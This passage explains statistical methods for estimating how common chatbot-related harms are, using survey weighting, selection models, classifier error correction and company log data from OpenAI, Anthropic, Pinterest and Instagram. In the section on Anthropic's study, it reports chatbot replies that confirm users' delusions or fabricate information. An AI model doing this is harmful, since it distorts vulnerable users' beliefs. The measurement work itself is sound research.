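If an online sample contains too many heavy users of AI, researchers can correct for this by giving each heavy user's answers less weight. They can do the same for age, education or anything else they asked about. For each correction, they need to know what share of the population belongs to each group.

### Post-stratification

Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 10 million adults answer an online survey about a harm from chatbots. Half of the respondents are heavy users, compared with a tenth of all adults.

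| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 10% | 90% |
| Respondents | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmed | 200 (4%) | 25 (0.5%) |
| Weight | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The raw estimate is 225 out of 10,000, or 2.25 per cent. Post-stratification gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The 200 harmed heavy users then count as 40 people and the 25 other harmed people as 45, so the estimate falls to 0.85 per cent.

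Careless answers from the under-represented group now matter more because each counts nine times as much as a heavy user's. If ten of the 25 had ticked yes by mistake, they would account for 0.18 of the 0.85 percentage points.

The method assumes that the people who answered in each group resemble those who didn't. Suppose that in both groups harmed people were twice as likely to answer as unharmed people, perhaps because the survey's title mentioned bad experiences with chatbots. The odds of harm in each group would then be twice as high among respondents as in the population. Among heavy users who answered, the odds were 4 to 96. Halving them gives 2 to 96, which is a rate of 2.04 per cent. For everyone else, the rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.25 per cent. The true prevalence would be 0.1 × 2.04 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.43 per cent.

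Weighting by usage cannot reveal this error, because the survey would look the same if the true figure were 0.85 per cent and harmed people were no more likely to respond than others. The usual 95 per cent interval, about 0.67 to 1.03 per cent, excludes the true figure. As Meng's identity implies, recruiting more people in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### Raking

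Post-stratifying by several characteristics requires a population count for every combination of them, whereas raking needs only the totals for each characteristic. Suppose researchers also know that 20 per cent of adults are under 30, but not how many of those are heavy users. In the sample, 2,500 of the heavy users and 1,000 of the others are under 30.

1. The researchers apply the usage weights, which leave the under-30s at 23 per cent of the weighted sample.
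2. They scale the under-30s down to 20 per cent and everyone else up to 80. This pushes heavy users down to 9.5 per cent.
3. They correct usage again, then age, until both totals match.

Suppose the harm rate is 6 per cent among heavy users under 30, 2 per cent among older heavy users and 0.5 per cent among everyone else. Raking keeps the sample's association between age and heavy use, which gives an estimate of about 4.5 per cent for young heavy users' share of adults and 0.83 per cent for the overall harm rate. But the same totals would also fit a country where none of the heavy users is under 30, with a harm rate of 0.65 per cent, or one where all of them are, with a rate of 1.05 per cent.

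*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) proposes reporting that whole range when researchers know only the separate totals. For Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish cantons with high support from those with low support. They would be wider for a harm concentrated in one combination of characteristics, such as young heavy users who live alone.

### Missing totals for AI use

All of this assumes that the 10 per cent figure is correct. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella note in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) that pollsters can usually adjust only for basics such as age, gender, race and education, because censuses leave out the more useful variables. National statistics seldom show how many adults spend hours a day with a chatbot or rely on one for company. A company's worldwide user count doesn't give the number of heavy users in one country either.

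Weighting for vulnerability is just as hard. A psychiatric survey may give the number of people with a psychotic disorder, but a researcher also needs to know how many of them use chatbots heavily.

Researchers can try a range of totals, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) suggests for characteristics measured in the sample but not in the population. The weighted estimate would be 0.68 per cent if heavy users were 5 per cent of adults, and 1.2 per cent if they were 20 per cent.

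### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Dividing 10,000 respondents by age, sex, education, region and chatbot use can produce thousands of groups, many with one member or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with this by first using a regression to predict the rate of harm in each group from its characteristics. The researcher then multiplies each prediction by the group's share of the population and adds up the results.

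A multilevel model pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average. Suppose 10 per cent of a group report harm, the average is 4 per cent, and true rates typically vary by about 2 points between groups. Arletti and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of between 4 and 5 per cent if the group has ten respondents, and about 9 per cent if it has 1,000.

This makes small groups' estimates less erratic, but it can hide a harm that falls heavily on a few people. If five of ten respondents in a group had been harmed, the same formula would still estimate the group's rate at below 10 per cent. The model does better if it includes whatever makes the group vulnerable, such as a history of psychosis.

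MRP needs characteristics that predict the harm well and a population count for every combination of them. Arletti and colleagues review research which found that the choice of characteristics mattered more than the choice of model. Like simpler weighting, MRP assumes that the people in each group who answered are representative of those who didn't. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes a newer version that adds each group's estimated chance of being in the sample as a predictor. This still doesn't account for harmed people being more likely to answer than others in their group.

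### Propensity weights

When census totals are missing, researchers can use a second survey to calculate propensity weights. This reference survey must be a probability sample with the same questions about age, AI use and so on, but it doesn't need questions about harm. Researchers combine the two samples and model how likely each kind of person was to join the opt-in sample. They then weight each opt-in respondent by one divided by that probability.

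Suppose a reference survey of 2,000 adults includes 200 heavy users and 1,800 others. The opt-in sample has 25 times as many heavy users as the reference survey, but only about 2.8 times as many other people. Heavy users were therefore nine times as likely to join, so each should count one-ninth as much as anyone else. The estimate is again 0.85 per cent. A reference survey can cover things no census asks about, such as loneliness or hours spent with a chatbot.

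The method assumes that the shared questions capture everything that affects both joining and harm. It also assumes that every kind of person had some chance of joining, which is false for people who are offline or in hospital.

The reference survey can also be wrong. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, combined 44 studies that compared such panels with official statistics or traditional surveys. The panels' estimates differed from the true value by an average of 23 per cent, and the error was about 19 points higher for very sensitive questions than for neutral ones. If the reference survey put heavy users at 12.3 per cent instead of 10, the estimate of harm would be 0.93 per cent.

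### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines a model of who joins with a model of who is harmed. In large samples it gives the right answer if either model is correct. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, developed a version for opt-in surveys that have a reference probability sample. In outline,

estimate = average predicted harm in the population + weighted average of the prediction errors in the sample

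Suppose the model of harm wrongly predicts 2.25 per cent for everybody. Its predictions are then 1.75 points too low for heavy users and 1.75 points too high for everyone else. With correct weights, the average error is 0.1 × 1.75 − 0.9 × 1.75, or −1.4 points, so the corrected estimate is 2.25 − 1.4, or 0.85 per cent. If the weights are wrong but the model correctly predicts 4 per cent for heavy users and 0.5 per cent for everyone else, the errors average zero in each group and the estimate is again 0.85 per cent.

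If harmed people have twice the odds of answering, both models are wrong and the estimate stays at 0.85 per cent instead of 0.43 per cent. Both models rely on the same measured characteristics, so the second cannot correct the error in the first.

Methods that share an assumption can agree closely and all be wrong, so agreement between them is weak evidence. In an example from *nonprobsvy* (2025), which documents a software package for these corrections, every method raises a raw figure of 66 per cent to about 70 per cent or more. The paper nevertheless treats the similar results of the modelling and doubly robust methods as grounds for "a certain degree of confidence".

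### Selection models

The economist James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, allows people's chance of answering to depend on the harm itself. It has one equation for taking part and another for being harmed, and it estimates how far the unmeasured influences on the two are correlated. In practice, this requires something that changes who takes part but has no effect on harm or on the answers people give. A randomly chosen payment can serve:

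| | Offered £5 | Offered £20 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Answered | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Reported harm | 300 (3%) | 600 (2%) |

Because the payments were assigned at random, both groups of 100,000 should contain about the same number of harmed people. The lower rate of harm among respondents offered £20 therefore suggests that harmed people were more willing to answer. The larger payment brought in 20,000 more respondents, of whom 300, or 1.5 per cent, were harmed.

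The researcher then has to use the model to guess the rate among the 70,000 people who turned down £20. The standard version assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a joint normal distribution, which here gives an overall prevalence of about 1 per cent. The prevalence would be 0.6 per cent if none of the 70,000 had been harmed, and 1.65 per cent if they had been harmed at the same rate as the last 20,000 people to join. The survey data are consistent with all three figures. *On the assumption of bivariate normality in selection models* describes ways to replace the normal distribution with other shapes, but the researcher still has to choose one.

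A rare harm also makes the comparison noisy. With a tenth as many invitations and the same percentages, the gap between 3 and 2 per cent would not be statistically significant.

Finding a variable that changes participation enough is difficult. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a survey e-mailed to 131,672 academics, with randomly varied reminders and rewards, such as a lottery ticket or a vote on a charity donation. Every variation raised participation, but only 3.3 per cent completed the survey, so a model must extrapolate to the other 96.7 per cent. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses a voting survey that randomly varied an advance postcard, the study's title and whether a cash payment was visible. None of these clearly affected who answered, so the paper relies on records of repeated contact attempts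 instead.

A selection model can change an estimate substantially. *Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* used the fact that some interviewers persuade more people than others to take an HIV test. The correction raised estimated prevalence among men from 12 to 21 per cent, because men with HIV seemed less willing to be tested. Shame might also keep victims of sexual deepfakes out of a survey. But the correction is valid only if interviewers' persuasiveness is unrelated to local HIV rates, and an online survey has no interviewers to compare.

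A Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown allowed an unusually direct test of these models. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of adults, randomly varied the payment for taking part, and linked everyone invited to official records, including those who never answered. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) found that the existing methods gave either very wide ranges or answers far from the truth. Larger payments attracted people even less like the non-participants, while reminder e-mails attracted people more like them.

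Dutz and colleagues explain this by separating people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. A model that accounted for both groups gave estimates closer to the truth, although they developed it on the same survey. Researchers studying AI harms may therefore learn little from a trend across payment levels about people who never open the e-mail.

### Corrected estimates against known values

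Researchers test these corrections on variables for which official figures exist. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared weighted estimates for 28 variables with government data. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for panels recruited at random.

The opt-in samples did especially badly on some experiences that most people have not had. Even after weighting, they overstated the share of adults who had received workers' compensation in the past year by 9 percentage points, and the share on food stamps by 16. With errors that large, a survey could not reliably measure a harm that affects 1 person in 100.

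Weighting also helped unevenly in newer tests. *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* (Rohr, Silber and Felderer 2025) checked eight German surveys and found that adjustment "somewhat improved" the opt-in ones. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) lists eight studies, including that one, in which adjustment did not consistently improve accuracy.

Prücklmair and Rendtel (2025), in *Alternative selection mechanisms in online surveys*, show how much depends on why people take part. They treated a high-quality German survey as the whole population, then repeatedly drew online samples from it under different rules. The table adds up the errors, in percentage points, across seven party categories and non-voters:

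| What drove participation | Unweighted | Raked on demographics | Also raked on life satisfaction, trust and party leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet habits and interest in politics | 21.1 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Posting about politics online | 22.2 | 23.1 | 13.4 |

Demographic weights nearly halved the error in one case and slightly increased it in the other. Among people who posted about politics, supporters of the far-right AfD were heavily over-represented. The party's true share was 5.9 per cent, but the estimate was 10.8 per cent from the unweighted samples and 13.2 per cent after raking on demographics. Weighting could similarly increase the error in a survey of AI harm that spread through forums where people complain about chatbots.

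Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026), in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, had more success. They asked the same questions of Twitter users and a probability sample, then weighted the Twitter users by demographics, political ideology and attitudes to technology, among other traits. This reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 political attitudes. However, they compared the Twitter sample with another survey rather than with known true values. Ideology also strongly predicts political attitudes, and researchers don't yet have an equally good predictor of who will be harmed by a chatbot.

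In Norway, where the true values were known, Dutz and colleagues found that weighting by a rich set of characteristics did little to reduce the bias, and that some common methods made it worse.

Weights also can't correct for people who lie about who they are. Langer reports that YouGov apologised for two 2024 surveys that seemed to show more young adults going to church, after finding fraudulent respondents concentrated in some of the groups the surveys emphasised. Weighting gives extra influence to anyone who falsely claims to belong to an under-represented group.

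### Reporting a range

If researchers don't know how harm affects people's willingness to answer, a single corrected figure is misleading. They can instead report bounds, which are the lowest and highest prevalence consistent with the data and a stated assumption.

Without any assumptions, all or none of the people who didn't answer could have been harmed, so prevalence in the survey of 10,000 people could be anywhere from 0.002 to 99.9 per cent. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so wide.

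*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) narrows the range of possible infection prevalence by limiting how strongly infection affects a person's odds of being tested. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it was enough to assume that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as others. By mid-April 2020, the resulting bounds showed that the death rate among infected people in Italy was well above that of flu.

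Replacing "infected" with "harmed" and "tested" with "surveyed" gives these bounds for the chatbot example:

| Harmed people's odds of answering, compared with others in their group | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Could be anything | 0.002% | 99.9% |
| The same or higher | 0.002% | 0.85% |
| Between half and twice | 0.43% | 1.66% |
| Between a third and three times | 0.29% | 2.45% |

Researchers set the limits on the odds by judgement, but they can test that judgement by adding survey questions whose answers are already known for the population. About 9 per cent of US adults have a food allergy, but the average estimate from Pew's weighted opt-in samples was about 15 per cent. A survey would produce the same error if people with allergies had 1.8 times the odds of answering it that other people had, although some of the gap may come from people wrongly answering yes. A factor of two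 is therefore not extreme, and a larger one could be needed for a harm that people are angry or ashamed about.

The bounds should also reflect uncertainty about the number of heavy users. If heavy users could be 5 to 20 per cent of adults, and harmed people have between half and twice the odds of answering, the range widens to between 0.34 and 2.33 per cent, before allowing for chance. In a country of 10 million adults, that is 34,000 to 233,000 people.

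## Counting signs of harm in company logs

A company that runs a chatbot already holds its users' conversations, so it can look for signs of harm without a survey. Records of use held by the company that runs an AI system are called platform data. They include people who would ignore a questionnaire or be too ashamed to answer it honestly. But the company sees only what people type, so it has to guess at the actual harm from the signs it can count.

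The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Staff write a definition of the sign they want to count, with examples of what qualifies.
2. They build a classifier, now usually a language model that receives the definition as a prompt.
3. They run it on a sample of conversations, or on all of them.
4. Experts read some of the conversations and check the classifier's labels.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of sign in October 2025:

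| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

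OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also warns that catching a useful share of the true cases means accepting some false positives. When a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than ill ones.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable. This agreement doesn't show how accurately the classifier identified users with signs of psychosis. Judging that requires the classifier's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases it doesn't flag), and OpenAI's post gives neither.

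In the post's tests, the updated model replied acceptably in 91 per cent of conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so it would be a mistake to apply the remaining 9 per cent to the 1.2 million users.

### Correcting for false alarms

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the prevalence with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests:

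true prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The formula works because the flagged group consists of the true cases that the classifier caught and the non-cases that it flagged by mistake. Here is what it does to OpenAI's 0.07 per cent if the classifier catches 80 per cent of true cases:

| Assumed specificity | True prevalence | People, out of 800 million | Flagged users who are true cases |
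|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0875% | 700,000 | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 600,000 | 86% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 | 29% |
| 99.93% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a classifier with a specificity of 99.93 per cent wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 unaffected users, which is enough to produce the whole 0.07 per cent. If we assume any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative number, which would mean that the assumption was wrong or that chance had lowered the count.

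Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If specificity is 99.95 per cent, lowering sensitivity from 80 to 50 per cent raises the estimate only from 0.025 to 0.04 per cent.

Heavy users may also be wrongly flagged more often. OpenAI doesn't explain how it uses flagged messages to count users, but suppose it counts anyone with at least one flagged message. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, then each week it will wrongly flag about 0.01 per cent of people who send ten messages and about 1 per cent of those who send a thousand.

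Measuring such a high specificity directly takes a lot of work. To be reasonably sure that the false-positive rate is below 0.01 per cent, experts would have to check about 30,000 unaffected users and find no false alarms. Checking a random sample of the users the classifier flagged takes less work. If clinicians confirmed 300 out of 500, about 60 per cent of the 0.07 per cent of users flagged would be genuine cases, or 0.042 per cent of all users. That would be a minimum, because it leaves out the cases the classifier missed. If it missed one in five genuine cases, the total would be about 0.053 per cent.

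Companies may be tempted to skip the experts and ask several AI models to vote. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that this can't work by itself. The models may have learned from the same data and may make the same mistakes, so without outside information about their accuracy, any prevalence from 0 to 100 per cent is consistent with their answers. A company that knows only minimum values for sensitivity and specificity can still calculate a range:

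- The highest possible prevalence is the share flagged ÷ the minimum sensitivity.
- The lowest is (the share flagged − the maximum false-positive rate) ÷ the minimum specificity.

If OpenAI's classifier had a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent and a specificity of at least 99.95 per cent, the true figure would be between 0.02 and 0.0875 per cent, a fourfold range before allowing for chance.

### From one week to a year

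OpenAI's figures cover users in a given week, so the share over a year depends on whether the same people are counted each week. If they are, and nobody joins or leaves ChatGPT, 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a year. If a new random set of users shows signs each week, the yearly share is about 3.6 per cent. If everyone affected has a single episode that lasts eight weeks, it is about 0.5 per cent.

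OpenAI could count how many different accounts its classifier flags over a month and over a year, but false alarms would build up in such a count. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of unaffected users each week (a specificity of 99.95 per cent), and the errors fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag about 2.6 per cent of them at least once in a year. The total would be much lower if the errors kept falling on the same people, such as novelists who write about hallucinations. Experts would therefore have to check a sample of the yearly list as well.

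### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader kind of harm in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these:

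| Potential for | What counted as severe |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical tasks, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe".

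Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of the conversations, or about 1,140. The other two kinds of disempowerment potential were rarer at this level, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user appeared severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. The rates varied greatly by subject. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, but under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all conversations.

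Anthropic's 0.076 per cent is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, though the figures are close. OpenAI counted users whose messages suggested an illness, whereas Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, including by making things up for a healthy user. The units also differ, because one user can have many conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had turned into actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Signs of distorted action, such as regret over sending a message that Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases of distorted value judgements.

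They describe these rates as a likely lower bound for three reasons. People who come to regret what they did may never return to tell Claude. Others don't realise anything went wrong, and most of the users with false beliefs still held them. The model also rated each conversation separately, so it couldn't connect advice in one with its consequences in another.

All three reasons concern missed cases, but false alarms could still make the rates too high. The 0.048 per cent amounts to about 720 conversations, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 4,000 would account for half of them. The researchers tuned the prompts for this part on only a handful of genuine examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious cases when they searched for those examples, which is some reassurance but doesn't establish an error rate.

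Sharma and colleagues tested the main ratings more thoroughly, though still on a small scale. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time. It was within one level 96 per cent of the time, but a one-level difference could still inflate the count of severe cases if Claude rated a conversation severe and the person rated it moderate. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

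A separate analysis covered more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. A company that relied on thumbs-down ratings to find this kind of harm would miss much of it.

### Checking more of the likely cases

Experts can't read enough random conversations to find many rare cases, but a company can use its classifier to choose which conversations they read. Suppose the classifier gives a high score to 10,000 out of a million conversations. Of these, 800 show real signs of psychosis, as do 198 of the others, so about 0.1 per cent of all the conversations show them. A random sample of 4,000 would include only about four of these 998 conversations.

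The company can instead pick 2,000 conversations at random from each group. Each high-scoring conversation in the sample then represents 5 conversations, and each low-scoring one represents 495. If experts find 160 cases in the high-scoring sample and none in the low-scoring sample, the estimate is 800. One case in the low-scoring sample would raise it to 1,295. The method gives the right answer on average. Its margin of error is about 62 per cent of the true figure, compared with 98 per cent for the random sample. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, so the experts would do better to read more conversations from that group.

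Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as selecting by number of views alone. Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise, because a few low-scoring items then carry very large weights. In the paper's simulation, the most extreme setting made the interval almost three times as wide as the recommended setting did.

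If the score becomes less accurate as users change, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because it still depends on new labels from a random sample with known selection probabilities. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline in the score, the interval widened by 63 per cent and the bias stayed below 0.3 per cent of the true value.

The main weakness of these estimates is the labelling. A language model supplies most of Pinterest's labels. If true prevalence is 0.1 per cent and the model has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about half of the violations it finds are false. A company that updates the model or rewrites the definition could therefore make prevalence appear to rise or fall when it has not. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to measure the error rates, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when false positives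 become a problem.

Chatbot companies would find such checks harder because private conversations are more sensitive than posts on Pinterest. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier's ratings on conversations from the feedback data, then applied the classifier to ordinary traffic. People who leave feedback may write differently from those who don't, so the classifier's error rates may be different on ordinary traffic.

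### When the users or the classifier change

A company may also want to label one batch of conversations and reuse the results for months. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) divides this into two stages. People first label a sample to measure how often each classifier score is right. The researcher then applies the classifier to later data without new labels, which requires an assumption about what has stayed the same.

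Suppose a classifier flags 1 per cent of conversations in January. Checks show that half of these are genuine cases of psychosis, along with 1 in 1,000 of the conversations it didn't flag, so prevalence is 0.6 per cent. In June it flags 2 per cent. There are two common ways to interpret the change:

- If half of the flagged conversations are still genuine, and still 1 in 1,000 of the rest, prevalence has risen to 1.1 per cent.
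- If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 1.8 per cent.

Wu and Resnick suggest that the second assumption suits conditions that affect what people write, the way an illness causes symptoms. The first is more natural when the words determine the label, as when readers decide whether a comment is rude. Psychosis seems to fit the second assumption. But if a popular film about AI conspiracies had led healthy users to write about them, all the extra flags could be false. In that case, prevalence would still be 0.6 per cent, and both methods would give wrong estimates.

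A more accurate classifier reduces the error caused by a wrong assumption. In one simulation, the true prevalence was 60 per cent. With the wrong assumption, a strong classifier gave an estimate of 53 per cent and a weak one gave 24 per cent.

The classifier itself can change without warning. In 2022, Wu and Resnick were tracking comments on news stories with Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. In May, it began to give many comments much lower scores. Estimates based on the raw scores fell at once, as did those that assumed stable sensitivity and specificity, although the comments had presumably not become less toxic so suddenly. The other method was much less affected. Wu and Resnick recommend trying two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the two sets of estimates agree. Collecting a second round of human labels would test the assumptions more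 directly.

Multicalibration deals with changes in who uses the chatbot or what they use it for. An ordinary calibrated classifier is right on average, so 35 per cent of the conversations it scores at 35 per cent are genuine cases. A multicalibrated one must also be right on average within many groups. Suppose half of the flagged conversations are personal and half are fiction, and that 60 per cent of the personal ones and 10 per cent of the fictional ones are genuine cases. The overall rate is 35 per cent. If fiction grows to 80 per cent of the flagged conversations, the overall rate falls to 20 per cent, but a company that uses the old average will still assume 35. A multicalibrated classifier keeps the two groups separate, so its estimate falls to 20 per cent as well.

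Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that multicalibration removes the bias when only the mix of people or texts changes. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew as the mix changed, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also reduced bias in tests on employment in different US states and on political texts from four countries.

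But the labelled data must cover whatever changes. If nobody recorded which conversations were fiction, or none of the labelled ones were in Hindi, the classifier has nothing to learn from. Multicalibration also fails if the same words change meaning within a group, for instance if a phrase that once suggested a delusion becomes a joke. Detecting such a change requires new labels.

Changes in how often signs of harm appear are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's feedback data, the share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or different people may have started leaving feedback.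 New models may also have contributed.

### What conversations leave out

Even a perfect classifier could not detect what happened after the chat. A user who describes a suicide plan and then stops writing may have died, called a friend or deleted the app.

About three-quarters of the ChatGPT users who shared their histories with Sehgal and colleagues also used other chatbots. If ChatGPT refuses to confirm a user's delusion and another chatbot agrees to, OpenAI's logs record only the refusal. Adding up several companies' figures would not solve this, because it would count the same person more than once.

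Harmed people who never used the chatbot are also missing, unless a user happens to mention them.

Most importantly, the logs include illness that the chatbot did not cause. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its users will inevitably be in distress. If 0.5 per cent of users already had a psychotic disorder, and one in seven of them revealed it in a message in a given week, the weekly figure would be 0.07 per cent even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT than of how many people it has made ill. A survey of the same users, such as the one OpenAI and MIT ran, can supply some of the missing information.

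### What OpenAI's Signals data add

OpenAI also regularly publishes statistics about how people use ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks messages down by topic, region, age group and whether they concern work, but none of these categories measures harm. Anyone can download and reuse the data.

The data are useful mainly for understanding exposure. For example, the self-expression category covers small talk, relationships, personal reflection and role play. If its share of messages rose among people aged 18 to 24, a larger share of their use would be of the kind in which Anthropic found the highest rates. But the category counts messages from someone in despair about a divorce together with fantasy role play.

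The figures also count messages rather than people. They give only shares and rankings, so they don't show how many users have personal conversations or how many messages those users send. According to the guide to the first version, OpenAI included only accounts with a stated age of at least 18, which leaves out the teenagers many of the surveys are about.

Adding a category for psychosis would not be enough. In the first version, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month. At its earlier estimate of 0.01 per cent, only about ten of those would show signs of psychosis. OpenAI also added random noise to protect privacy and rounded each share to three decimal places, so 0.01 per cent (0.0001) would appear as 0.000.

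OpenAI could instead publish the number of users its classifier flags each month and each year, along with the total number of users and the results of expert checks on random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts. Adding enough random noise to hide any one person's presence in the data would barely change a count of 560,000.

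## Linking survey answers to platform data

Company logs don't record whether a chatbot user later lost a job or went into hospital. Researchers can ask about that in a survey, but few respondents will remember exactly what a chatbot told them three months ago, or which version they were using. Linking the two sources for the same people fills both gaps. It also lets researchers see how people who ignored the survey use the product.

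Matching totals from a survey and a classifier do not show that both identified the same people. If a classifier flags 100 of 10,000 users, and 100 of the 10,000 report harm in a survey, the two groups could be identical or have nobody in common. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT logs for whole groups, without linking individuals. The surveys gave a workable idea of how much people used ChatGPT, and the logs added detail about how they used it and for what. This design protects privacy, but it could not show whether flagged users are the ones who were harmed.

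There are three main ways to link a person's survey answers to their platform data. A company can survey its own users and match each answer to the account it came from. Researchers can survey users and ask them to export and share their records. Or a company can let outside researchers analyse linked records in a secure setting.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Social media companies linked survey answers to platform data before chatbot companies did. In June and July 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of its users about bad experiences on the app. Instagram (2024), an internal slide deck that later became a court exhibit, describes the method. Each person answered questions about five issues picked at random from a list of 22. For each issue, they could say that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago or never. Staff then attached log data to the answers, such as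 the person's country, number of followers and time spent on the app.

The company also surveyed a control group that had not received its latest well-being features. People with the features were less likely to report seeing violent images that bothered them, but more likely to report worries about their data. This comparison needed both logs to identify who had the features and a survey to find out what had bothered users.

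Overall, 51.6 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. This figure is a poor measure of harm because the 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app crash. Answers about particular issues are more useful. The share who had seen someone bully another user in the past week ranged from 10.6 per cent of people aged 45 and over to 31.1 per cent of those aged 22 to 26.

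Meta, which owns Instagram, published a much smaller figure for the same period. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) reports that such content made up 0.05 to 0.06 per cent of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. Meta's figure is a share of views and the survey's is a share of people, so they can both be correct. At Meta's rate, someone who views 500 posts a week would see about 0.28 bullying posts on average. If those posts were spread evenly, about 24 per cent of such users would see at least one each week, well within the survey's range.

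The two measures also used different definitions, since Meta's metric covered content that broke its rules while the survey let users decide what counted as an insult or a threat. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021, raised this gap in an email to Mark Zuckerberg (Bejar 2023, in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). His example was a comment on his 16-year-old daughter's video about cars, "Get back to the kitchen," which upset her deeply but was nowhere near breaking the rules. Bejar pointed out that the company did not know what share of the content people experienced as harassment or racism violated its policies.

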